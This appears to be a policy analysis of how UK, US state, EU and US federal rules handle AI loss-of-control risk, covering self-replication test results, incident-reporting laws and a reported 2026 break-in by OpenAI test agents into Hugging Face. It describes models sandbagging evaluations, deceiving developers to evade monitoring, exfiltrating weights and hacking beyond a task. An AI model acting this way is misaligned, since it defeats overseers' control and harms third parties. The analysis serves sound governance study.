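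Geologists have the deposits of past supervolcano eruptions, though Willis and colleagues note gaps in the record and doubts about the global effects. The direct effects of a nuclear war would be well understood, because weapons scientists have measured many explosions, but the indirect effects on climate and food are less certain. For each of these hazards, researchers can study one part of the causal chain without having seen the whole catastrophe.

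Nobody has an equation that connects a measurable property of an AI system to the harm it would do if humans lost control of it. If one model scores twice as high as another on a test, nobody knows whether it is twice as dangerous or a thousand times as dangerous. PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* describes a study that compared misaligned AI with solar flares, supervolcanoes and pandemics, and concluded that AI most likely poses the greatest risk of global catastrophe. The ranking may be right, but it compares hazards that have left a physical or historical record with one that has not. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science, still called loss of control "hypothesized", according to ASIS International.

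### Testing for the preconditions

Astronomers look for objects on dangerous paths long before any impact. Similarly, AI researchers can list what a system would have to be able to do to escape human control, and then test which of those things current models can do.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science department, does this for self-replication. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Ministers renamed it in February 2025 to reflect, as Good Ancestors notes, a stronger focus on "AI safety for national security". The examples in their announcement all involved an offender: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The announcement also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

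The British institute nevertheless kept its work on loss of control, a danger that involves no attacker. Two months after its name changed, it published RepliBench, a set of self-replication tests, and that July it launched a fund for research on AI alignment, which aims to make systems pursue the goals people intend. When Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025, system autonomy disappeared from its published list of risks. The new name and the new administration are not enough to explain this omission, because the British institute continued its work even though its new name also included "security" and voters had replaced the government that set it up in the election of July 2024.

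RepliBench divides self-replication into four stages. A model would have to obtain money and computing power, copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the developer's systems, install itself on new machines, and keep running there. The tests cover parts of these stages in controlled settings. In 2025, models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble passing banks' identity checks and setting up lasting copies. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025.

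A 60 per cent success rate does not mean a 60 per cent chance of escape, because the test environments are simpler than the real internet, nobody is trying to catch the model, and the testers tell it what to do. Succeeding at separate tasks is also easier than completing them all in order. A model with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages would have a 0.6^4, or about 13 per cent, chance of completing all four. At 5 per cent a stage, the chance would be about 1 in 160,000. These numbers are only illustrative, since real stages are not independent and the institute's figure is an average over tasks, but steady progress on the parts can produce a much sharper rise in the chance of completing the whole.

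The tests also measure ability rather than inclination. A model that can copy itself may never try to without instructions, depending on its training and what its operators let it access. Low scores, on the other hand, may understate the risk. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, so a model that held back during a test would look safer than it was. High scores are better evidence than low ones because a model cannot easily fake a skill it lacks.

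Turning such results into a likelihood is still a research problem. In July 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed loss-of-control risk assessment as a separate research priority. A government can write a scenario before that research is finished. British officials could describe a model that copies itself to servers abroad and name the department that would respond, so that local planners know whom to call. They could give the likelihood as a range across several scores and revise it as test results change.

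## California, New York and the EU: loss of control written into law

California's legislators wrote loss of control into law without waiting for an estimate of its probability. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the Act in a database of AI laws, includes the legislature's finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

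When California adopted SB 53, loss of control had almost none of the six features of a legible hazard. The legibility explanation predicts that binding rules on such a danger will come late. But California's rules came 13 months before the White House attached penalties to DNA screening, even though biological weapons had had a list and agencies since the 1990s. SB 53 is therefore the hardest case for the explanation so far, and how well the explanation fits depends largely on how the drafters described the danger.

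### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The Act's central term is "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying, damaging or losing property worth more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

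- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon (the weapons clause)
- acts without meaningful human supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human" (the crimes clause)
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user" (the control clause)

Biden's 2023 definition covered much the same dangers as California's Act, but it had no figures. With the Act's figures, a lawyer can usually decide after an event whether it was big enough to count. For injuries, the threshold is more than 50 people seriously hurt. The figures help much less before an event, because the developer has to guess both whether a model could evade control and how many people it would hurt. The Act gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material" and leaves that judgement to the companies, whereas British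 officials had to put a number on each hazard before they could score it.

The Act excludes harm of any size if it comes from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form or from lawful activity by the federal government, or if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage to property.

### Describing a machine's act as a crime

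Murder and theft require a person with a guilty state of mind, so an AI system cannot commit them. Under the crimes clause, the test is therefore whether the model's conduct would have been one of the listed crimes if a human had done it. Suppose an unsupervised agent that handles a company's payments tricks a bank into transferring $1.2 billion. A person who did this would be guilty of theft by false pretences, and the loss exceeds $1 billion, so the event fits the definition. An official can reach that conclusion from a criminal code and a bank statement, without explaining why the agent did it.

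Defining loss of control in terms of human crimes is inexact because the listed crimes normally require intent. Murder in California requires malice, and theft requires intent to take someone else's property. The drafters did not specify the hypothetical human's state of mind. They may have meant only outward conduct to count, but a defence lawyer could argue otherwise.

The list of crimes is also short, and it leaves out manslaughter. An agent running a regional power network might misread its data and cut off several hospitals, causing 60 patients to die. A human operator who carelessly did the same might be guilty of manslaughter, but hardly of murder or assault. The agent would have done its assigned job badly, but it would not have attacked a computer, given anyone a weapon or evaded anyone's control, so on a natural reading none of the clauses would cover these deaths.

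The control clause is not based on a human crime. The legislators named the danger directly, but they did not define "evading" or "control", or "loss of control" where it appears later in the Act. A model that keeps running for one minute after being told to stop has arguably evaded control, and so has one that nobody can ever switch off. The Act distinguishes the two cases by the casualties or dollar damage they cause. This let legislators put loss of control in the same definition as a chemical weapon and measure both in the same units, although nobody had agreed on how to measure control itself.

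### What companies must report, and to whom

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train frontier models must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The framework must also explain how the company manages risks from using its models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company sends a summary of its assessments of internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency.

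All developers of frontier models, whatever their revenue, must also report "critical safety incidents", of which the Act recognises four kinds:

- somebody or something gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- people lose control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury"
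- a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and outside a test designed to produce such behaviour

A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use.

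Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, so a company may have to report a warning sign. This is unusual for a danger that officials elsewhere had declined to assign to anyone. But the developer is the first to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk.

The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Smaller developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the Act's civil penalties do not apply to them.

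The legislators made an existing agency, Cal OES, responsible for a new danger, and within the agency the work went to staff who deal with attacks. Cal OES explains the law's reporting duties on a web page called *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. At a legislative hearing on AI in August 2026, Cal OES was represented by Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the agency's Homeland Security Division.

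The hearing concerned a break-in that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Snow said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, has called this gap in the law a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody outside the government can yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and Cal OES does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027.

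OpenAI asked California for a stricter law in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. A model that copied itself to a legitimately rented server would not bypass another organisation's security, so the amendment would close the gap that the break-in exposed but leave much of the rest open.

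In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to keep its promises when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

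### New York's shorter deadline

Legislators elsewhere have copied SB 53 closely, which supports the view in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) that California's choices will affect AI governance in other places. The clearest example is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

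The first version would have covered more cases of lost control. According to Mondaq, developers would have had 72 hours to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request ...". They would have had to report such events even if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one.

That example is missing from the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. The change brought the two states' laws closer together and may make compliance easier for companies that operate in both, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Uniformity is enough to explain the change, so the change is weak evidence that anyone in New York thought unrequested behaviour harmless. The dropped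 wording also had a weakness, because coding agents constantly do small things that nobody asked for, and companies would have had to decide each time whether they pointed to critical harm.

New York kept the 72-hour limit, which runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Every two years, each large developer must also file a statement naming its owners and three people whom officials can contact, and it must pay a share of the office's costs. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Of all the rules on frontier AI, this filing most resembles Scott's land register, because both record who the owners are and whom to bill.

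### The EU's four risks

The EU's text is the broadest of the three. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign it, but signing gives them a recognised way to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

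The Code describes loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication, the pursuit of power and resistance to having goals changed among the possible sources. It sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of financial damage. Signatories must test a model for each of the four risks, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office. They must consider what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, so measuring its hacking ability would not be enough to meet the Code's terms for loss of control.

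Europe had no agency for this danger either, so the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024. The EU therefore created a new office and produced the most complete description of loss of control, while a state that used its disaster agency produced the narrower one. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and specialists wrote the Code as a voluntary text, so they had less need to compromise than legislators do. The AI Office opened its first checks under the AI Act on 14 October 2026 because of agents escaping control, according to the Ukrainian outlet Inshe.tv.

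### A model that copies itself

Suppose a frontier model that its developer is using internally copies its weights to rented servers abroad. Four days later, an engineer notices and shuts the copies down. Nobody is hurt, and the only cost is the server rental.

Under California's Act, the copying was an unauthorised removal of the weights, and the developer plainly lost control of the model for four days. But the Act covers both kinds of incident only when they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. There was also no harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, so only the deception category remains. If the model used an open connection and left ordinary logs, the developer has nothing to report. If it falsified the logs, the developer must decide whether this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could argue that the copies did nothing after leaving its systems.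 That argument seems weak, since a model leaving its developer's systems and hiding the fact is about as clear a warning as one could expect before any harm occurs.

The same analysis applies in New York, but companies have less time to file. Signatories of the EU Code must report in more cases. The Code counts a model's removal of its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days of becoming aware of it. A company that had not signed could argue that harmless copying is not a serious incident under the AI Act, which defines such incidents by harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

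| What happens | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies itself openly and nobody is hurt | no report | no report | 5 days |
| It also deceives its developer, which shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
| It does the same in a test designed to provoke that deception | no report | no report | 5 days, if the weights really left |
| The copying leads to somebody's injury | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |

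Even the Code, which has signatories assess the danger beforehand as loss of control, has them report the event as a cybersecurity breach, a category that companies and regulators already had.

A Californian developer that was not required to report the episode could still mention it in its quarterly summary to Cal OES. An engineer who thought the company was hiding a serious danger could go to the attorney general, and SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing such risks from retaliation if they do. This might bring out some of the practical knowledge that a form misses. But the engineer needs reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" or that the company has broken the law, so a feeling that a model has begun to behave oddly would not be enough.

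### Harms without an incident

The "single incident" condition excludes harms that build up in small amounts. Suppose unsupervised agents commit 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each. The total is $2 billion, twice the Act's figure, but no single fraud comes near it. The parents of two teenagers who killed themselves after long relationships with chatbots have sued in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*. Sixty such deaths in separate conversations would not count as one incident, and the chatbots would not have done anything on the Act's list. Lost jobs are not injuries or property damage in the ordinary sense. When a government or company willingly hands its decisions to AI systems, no system has evaded anyone's control.

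A practical defence of the condition is that a reporting duty needs an event with a date, since a 15-day deadline that runs from discovery is hard to apply to a trend. But the same definition governs the frameworks and risk assessments that companies must publish, and these would work for gradual harms. A developer could assess the effect of its models on fraud or teenagers' mental health each year without waiting for an incident.

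On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill with a wider definition of AI incidents. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, described in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), would have the Energy Department test advanced models before release and collect data on "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A developer that released a model without complying would be fined $1 million a day. The bill shows that legislators can include slow harms in a bill, although the drafters had to classify slow erosion as an incident. Reason thought the bill unlikely to pass as written, and Congress has not passed it.

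### Federal bills in late 2026

By October 2026 Anthropic had shown lawmakers in Washington a draft bill that used California's wording. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

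Under the draft bill, independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk they found. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

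The draft keeps evasion of control among the grounds for action, and it would add a power to stop models, which SB 53 lacks. But the word "imminent" suits some dangers better than others. An evaluator might well apply it to a cyberattack in preparation, and less easily to a model that had copied itself abroad and then done nothing, though waiting might be the most dangerous course. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. Export controls forced it to halt access to two of its models in June, and the ban on action by other agencies would presumably prevent a repeat.

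Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the House bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks.

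On 1 October, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which takes another route. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. SB 53's drafters imagined a human in the machine's place, whereas this bill would base liability partly on what the people behind the agent knew. It would not cover an agent that escaped control without hacking anyone.

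### Who pays when an agent acts

Reporting laws help officials learn what happened, but they don't compensate victims. The New York Act expressly creates no right for victims to sue. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop the models.

Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, explains why existing law is hard to apply to the break-in. If an OpenAI employee had done it to cheat on a company exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had not been careless, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work. But an AI system is not an employee or a legal person. The federal hacking law applies to those who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission, and Weil reads it as written for humans. A victim would therefore have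 to prove that people at OpenAI were negligent, although the field has no settled standard of care and the company holds most of the evidence.

A separate California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, Srinivasan (2026) points out that the law does not settle which company should pay when several companies' agents cause harm together. One company's agent may pass a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third, and harm may come from a combination that no person chose. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records that trace such chains. New York's Act preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

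Contracts can shift liability again. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that one of the biggest providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. But Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at a panel in October that existing laws on negligence, product liability and unfair business practices could all apply, and that lawyers will pursue companies rather than the model (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

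Making developers liable for AI systems as employers are for employees would help least in the cases that worry people most. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which must pay if its bouncer is too rough with a customer, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a high score on a test that OpenAI had set, so they resemble the rough bouncer. A model that pursued a goal its developer never intended would resemble the bouncer who left his post, and the developer would probably escape liability.

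Weil proposes making frontier developers liable in the same way as keepers of wild animals. A tiger's owner pays for the injuries it causes even if the cage was sound, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness or show what the tiger wanted. This suits loss of control better than any rule that depends on intent. But lawsuits come after the harm, and the damages from a large enough disaster could exceed the company's worth. The October panel therefore discussed compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on liability for nuclear accidents.

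## The June 2026 US executive order: a cyber danger assigned to existing agencies

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic warned about AI hacking when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Eight weeks later, on 2 June, President Trump signed an order that divided the problem among the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and several other bodies. He didn't need to create a department or ask Congress for new legislation, because agencies and laws for dealing with hacking already existed, along with known culprits and a long record of past attacks.

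### What the April tests found

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it first to about 40 large companies so that they could repair their software before similar models spread. Britain's AI Security Institute then tested it independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it.

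Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over the ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three attempts that finished account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much better than Opus 4.6. The main advance was that some attempts now finished. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

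The test was easier than a real attack. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

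The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version completed all the institute's simulations. In November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. By February it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and the spring models exceeded even that trend.

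Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. According to Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities*, they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its release.

Senior American officials acted before the British results came out. A week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and two security companies about how to respond to cyberattacks (Varghese, 2026, *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*). On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Anthropic would hold back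 the public release "until our officials have figured everything out" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*). Ten days after the announcement, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was preparing to meet Anthropic's chief executive (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

### The cancelled signing

Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but called it off while executives he had invited were on their way to Washington, according to Fortune (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, an adviser on AI, had all spoken to him since the previous evening. Trump said he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. A source told Axios that the whole thing was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive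 order*, 2026). "Doomers" is a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

Twelve days later he signed a slightly different version. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft let the government examine a powerful model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners, and the signed order cut this to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. The other notable change added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted.

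The dispute was therefore about how long companies would have to wait, and it did not change how work was divided among the security agencies. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Neither comparison suggests that the industry's objections led to the removal of a passage on loss of control.

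### Who received which task

The official text of the order is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The table lists the order's main instructions beside the work each body was already doing. The dates are calculated from the order's 30-day and 60-day deadlines.

| Task in the order | Body in charge | Due | Earlier work it extends |
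|---|---|---|---|
| Test models' hacking ability and decide which are "covered frontier models" | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | 1 August 2026 | protecting classified and military networks |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July 2026 | sharing threat information with banks |
| Issue binding directives and widen access to defensive tools | CISA | 2 July 2026 | defending civilian federal networks |
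| Give priority to prosecuting people who hack with AI | Attorney General | no date | enforcing the laws on hacking and fraud |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August 2026 | the Tech Force recruitment scheme |

The NSA collects foreign communications and also helps to secure the government's most sensitive computers. Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, explains in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the NSA's director is the "National Manager" for the security of classified and military networks. Under the order, the director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model's hacking ability is high enough for the "covered" label. The agency already judged how well networks would withstand an attacker, and the order extends that work to software an attacker could use.

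The Treasury is a less obvious choice to run the clearinghouse, which is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. A Treasury office already passes information about cyber threats to banks and coordinates responses to incidents in the financial sector. But flaws in operating systems and browsers affect hospitals and water companies as much as banks, and Horizon observes that six months earlier few people would have predicted a leading role for the Treasury in AI policy.

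The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding operational directives to civilian federal agencies. In 2021 it used one to make them fix every flaw on a published list of those that attackers were known to be using. Trump told CISA to issue more directives and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. CISA was the right agency for this work but did not necessarily have enough staff to do it. Horizon reports that it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

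The instruction to prosecutors relies on existing federal laws against identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud, and creates no new offence. It applies to "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer. The order mentions AI agents once, as something a criminal might use to get at data. If an agent broke into a computer that nobody had told it to attack, prosecutors would have to look for a person who had broken one of those laws.

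### A label based on hacking ability

The label depends on the NSA's tests of what a model can do, whereas the compute thresholds in Biden's order and the EU's law are based on the number of operations used to train it. The label could therefore cover an efficient model from a small company and leave out a large but less capable one. A drawback is that the benchmarks are classified, and officials share the results with developers only "as appropriate".

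A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before handing the model to other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners. The period ends when the first outside partners get the model, although press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

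Critics said the program was not fully voluntary. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." His point has some force, since a company cannot inspect the test or appeal the result. But the order attaches no duty or penalty to the label, which makes it much less burdensome than the EU's classification of models with systemic risk. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, the designation process will probably operate as a classified intelligence function, because the NSA's director makes the decision instead of a civilian standards body.

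The choice of the NSA also displaced CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which had been doing the most similar work. CAISI already had voluntary agreements with the main developers and a mandate to lead evaluations of cyber and biological capabilities. The order gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consultative role. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the testing. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that by late August the NSA had a leading role in the new programme and its deputy director wanted access to "all" models, though he did not say which companies were taking part.

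Officials also had a stronger tool that the order does not mention. Ten days after the signing, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by switching them off for every customer. The instruction rested on export controls, which the Commerce Department had until then mostly used on AI hardware such as chips. More than 100 security specialists asked the administration to withdraw it. They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", as Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports. The government could thus move quickly from a voluntary scheme for a familiar danger to a compulsory restriction, because another office already had the legal power.

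### Control in the order and in the memorandum

The words "control", "alignment" and "autonomy" do not appear in the order. It would cover an obedient model that was very good at hacking, but not a model that deceived its operators and was poor at hacking. The test would still cover part of the danger, because a model would probably have to get past its developer's security to copy itself out of their systems, and the NSA's benchmarks may measure that skill. They would not show whether the model was inclined to use it.

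Control does appear in a second document, which Trump signed a few days later. It concerns the military, the intelligence services and other national security agencies. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), these agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Each word has a definition:

- Controllability is the ability to watch how a system works and what it produces, and to correct it when necessary.
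- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.

Together these come close to what researchers mean by keeping AI under human control and aligning its goals with what people intend. They are more exact than anything in Biden's order, which left "evasion of human control" undefined. However, the requirement covers only the systems that national security agencies use, not a model that a company is training or running in its own laboratory.

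The instructions for carrying it out are also uneven. Agencies must prioritize research on controllability and steerability, but the memorandum sets no date for this. The NSA and the director of national intelligence have 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum says testing should assure confidentiality, integrity, availability, reliability and interoperability. The first three are the traditional aims of computer security. The list omits controllability and steerability, so the agencies could submit methods that satisfied it without testing either.

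The same paragraph shows that the drafters cared most about the government's control over its own military systems. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially alter a system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) connects this requirement with the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused in February to let the military use Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Here the party that might take control away is a supplier, and the remedy is a contract clause. As a side effect, a developer that noticed its model misbehaving in military use could not turn it off from outside without the government's approval.

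The memorandum also cancelled Biden's October 2024 memorandum, including its instruction to test new models for "system autonomy". The commerce secretary had already dropped that subject from his list in 2025.

### Why hacking moved so fast

Klare also attributes the administration's change of course to evidence that advanced models had got round the limits their programmers set. That evidence may have made officials more cautious in general, but it had little apparent effect on the order, whose tasks all concern software flaws, network defence or people who commit crimes with AI.

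The evidence about hacking was better than the evidence on most AI dangers. Security engineers can test whether a flaw is real and then repair it. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's director had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". An unnamed official told the Associated Press, more cautiously, that the model had found certain weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The public learned of this test only after the signing, so its influence on the drafting is hard to judge. In April, officials were relying largely on Anthropic's description of its own product.

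Comparing cyber with biology helps separate the effect of evidence from the effect of existing agencies. At the start of 2026, the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons fitted federal agencies about as well as hacking did, yet the order does not mention it, and the NSA's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. Biology had no result that spring as striking as the one from Mythos. The comparison is imperfect because officials were also working on biology separately, through the overdue policy on DNA orders. It still suggests that the evidence determined when the White House acted. The existing agencies explain why it could assign the work within weeks and set deadlines of 30 and 60 days.

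Pressure from likely victims is harder to find in the record. Bloomberg reports that officials summoned the banks at short notice, but not that the banks had asked for anything. Banks have sometimes objected to the capital that regulators make them hold against cyberattacks and other operational failures. The lobbying that reporters documented came from technology companies and weakened the order. The banks probably did influence which agencies got the work, because the Treasury is responsible for the financial sector's security and Bessent pushed for faster action.

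The banks also show that a danger can be legible because officials can identify its likely victims. Every bank at the April meeting was on the regulators' list of institutions whose failure would threaten the whole financial system, so Bessent and Powell knew at once whom to call. Officials worried about loss of control could have called the developers, but they would have had no such list of the people it might harm.

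Legibility explains the choice of agency less well. If the government had chosen the agencies that fit best, CAISI would probably have tested the models and CISA would have run the clearinghouse. The work went instead to the NSA, which had more technical staff and better access to secrets, and to a department whose secretary had taken a personal interest. Horizon attributes CAISI's uncertain position partly to politics. Several agencies could plausibly claim hacking as their business, so officials could argue about which should lead, but the danger itself was never in doubt.

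## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: loss of control treated as hacking

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack it. The break-in had a victim, a date and a log of more than 17,000 actions, all of which people who considered loss of control speculative could previously say it lacked. If the legibility explanation is right, governments should have responded quickly but treated the incident as hacking, because they already had offices and laws for that.

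### Who noticed what, and when

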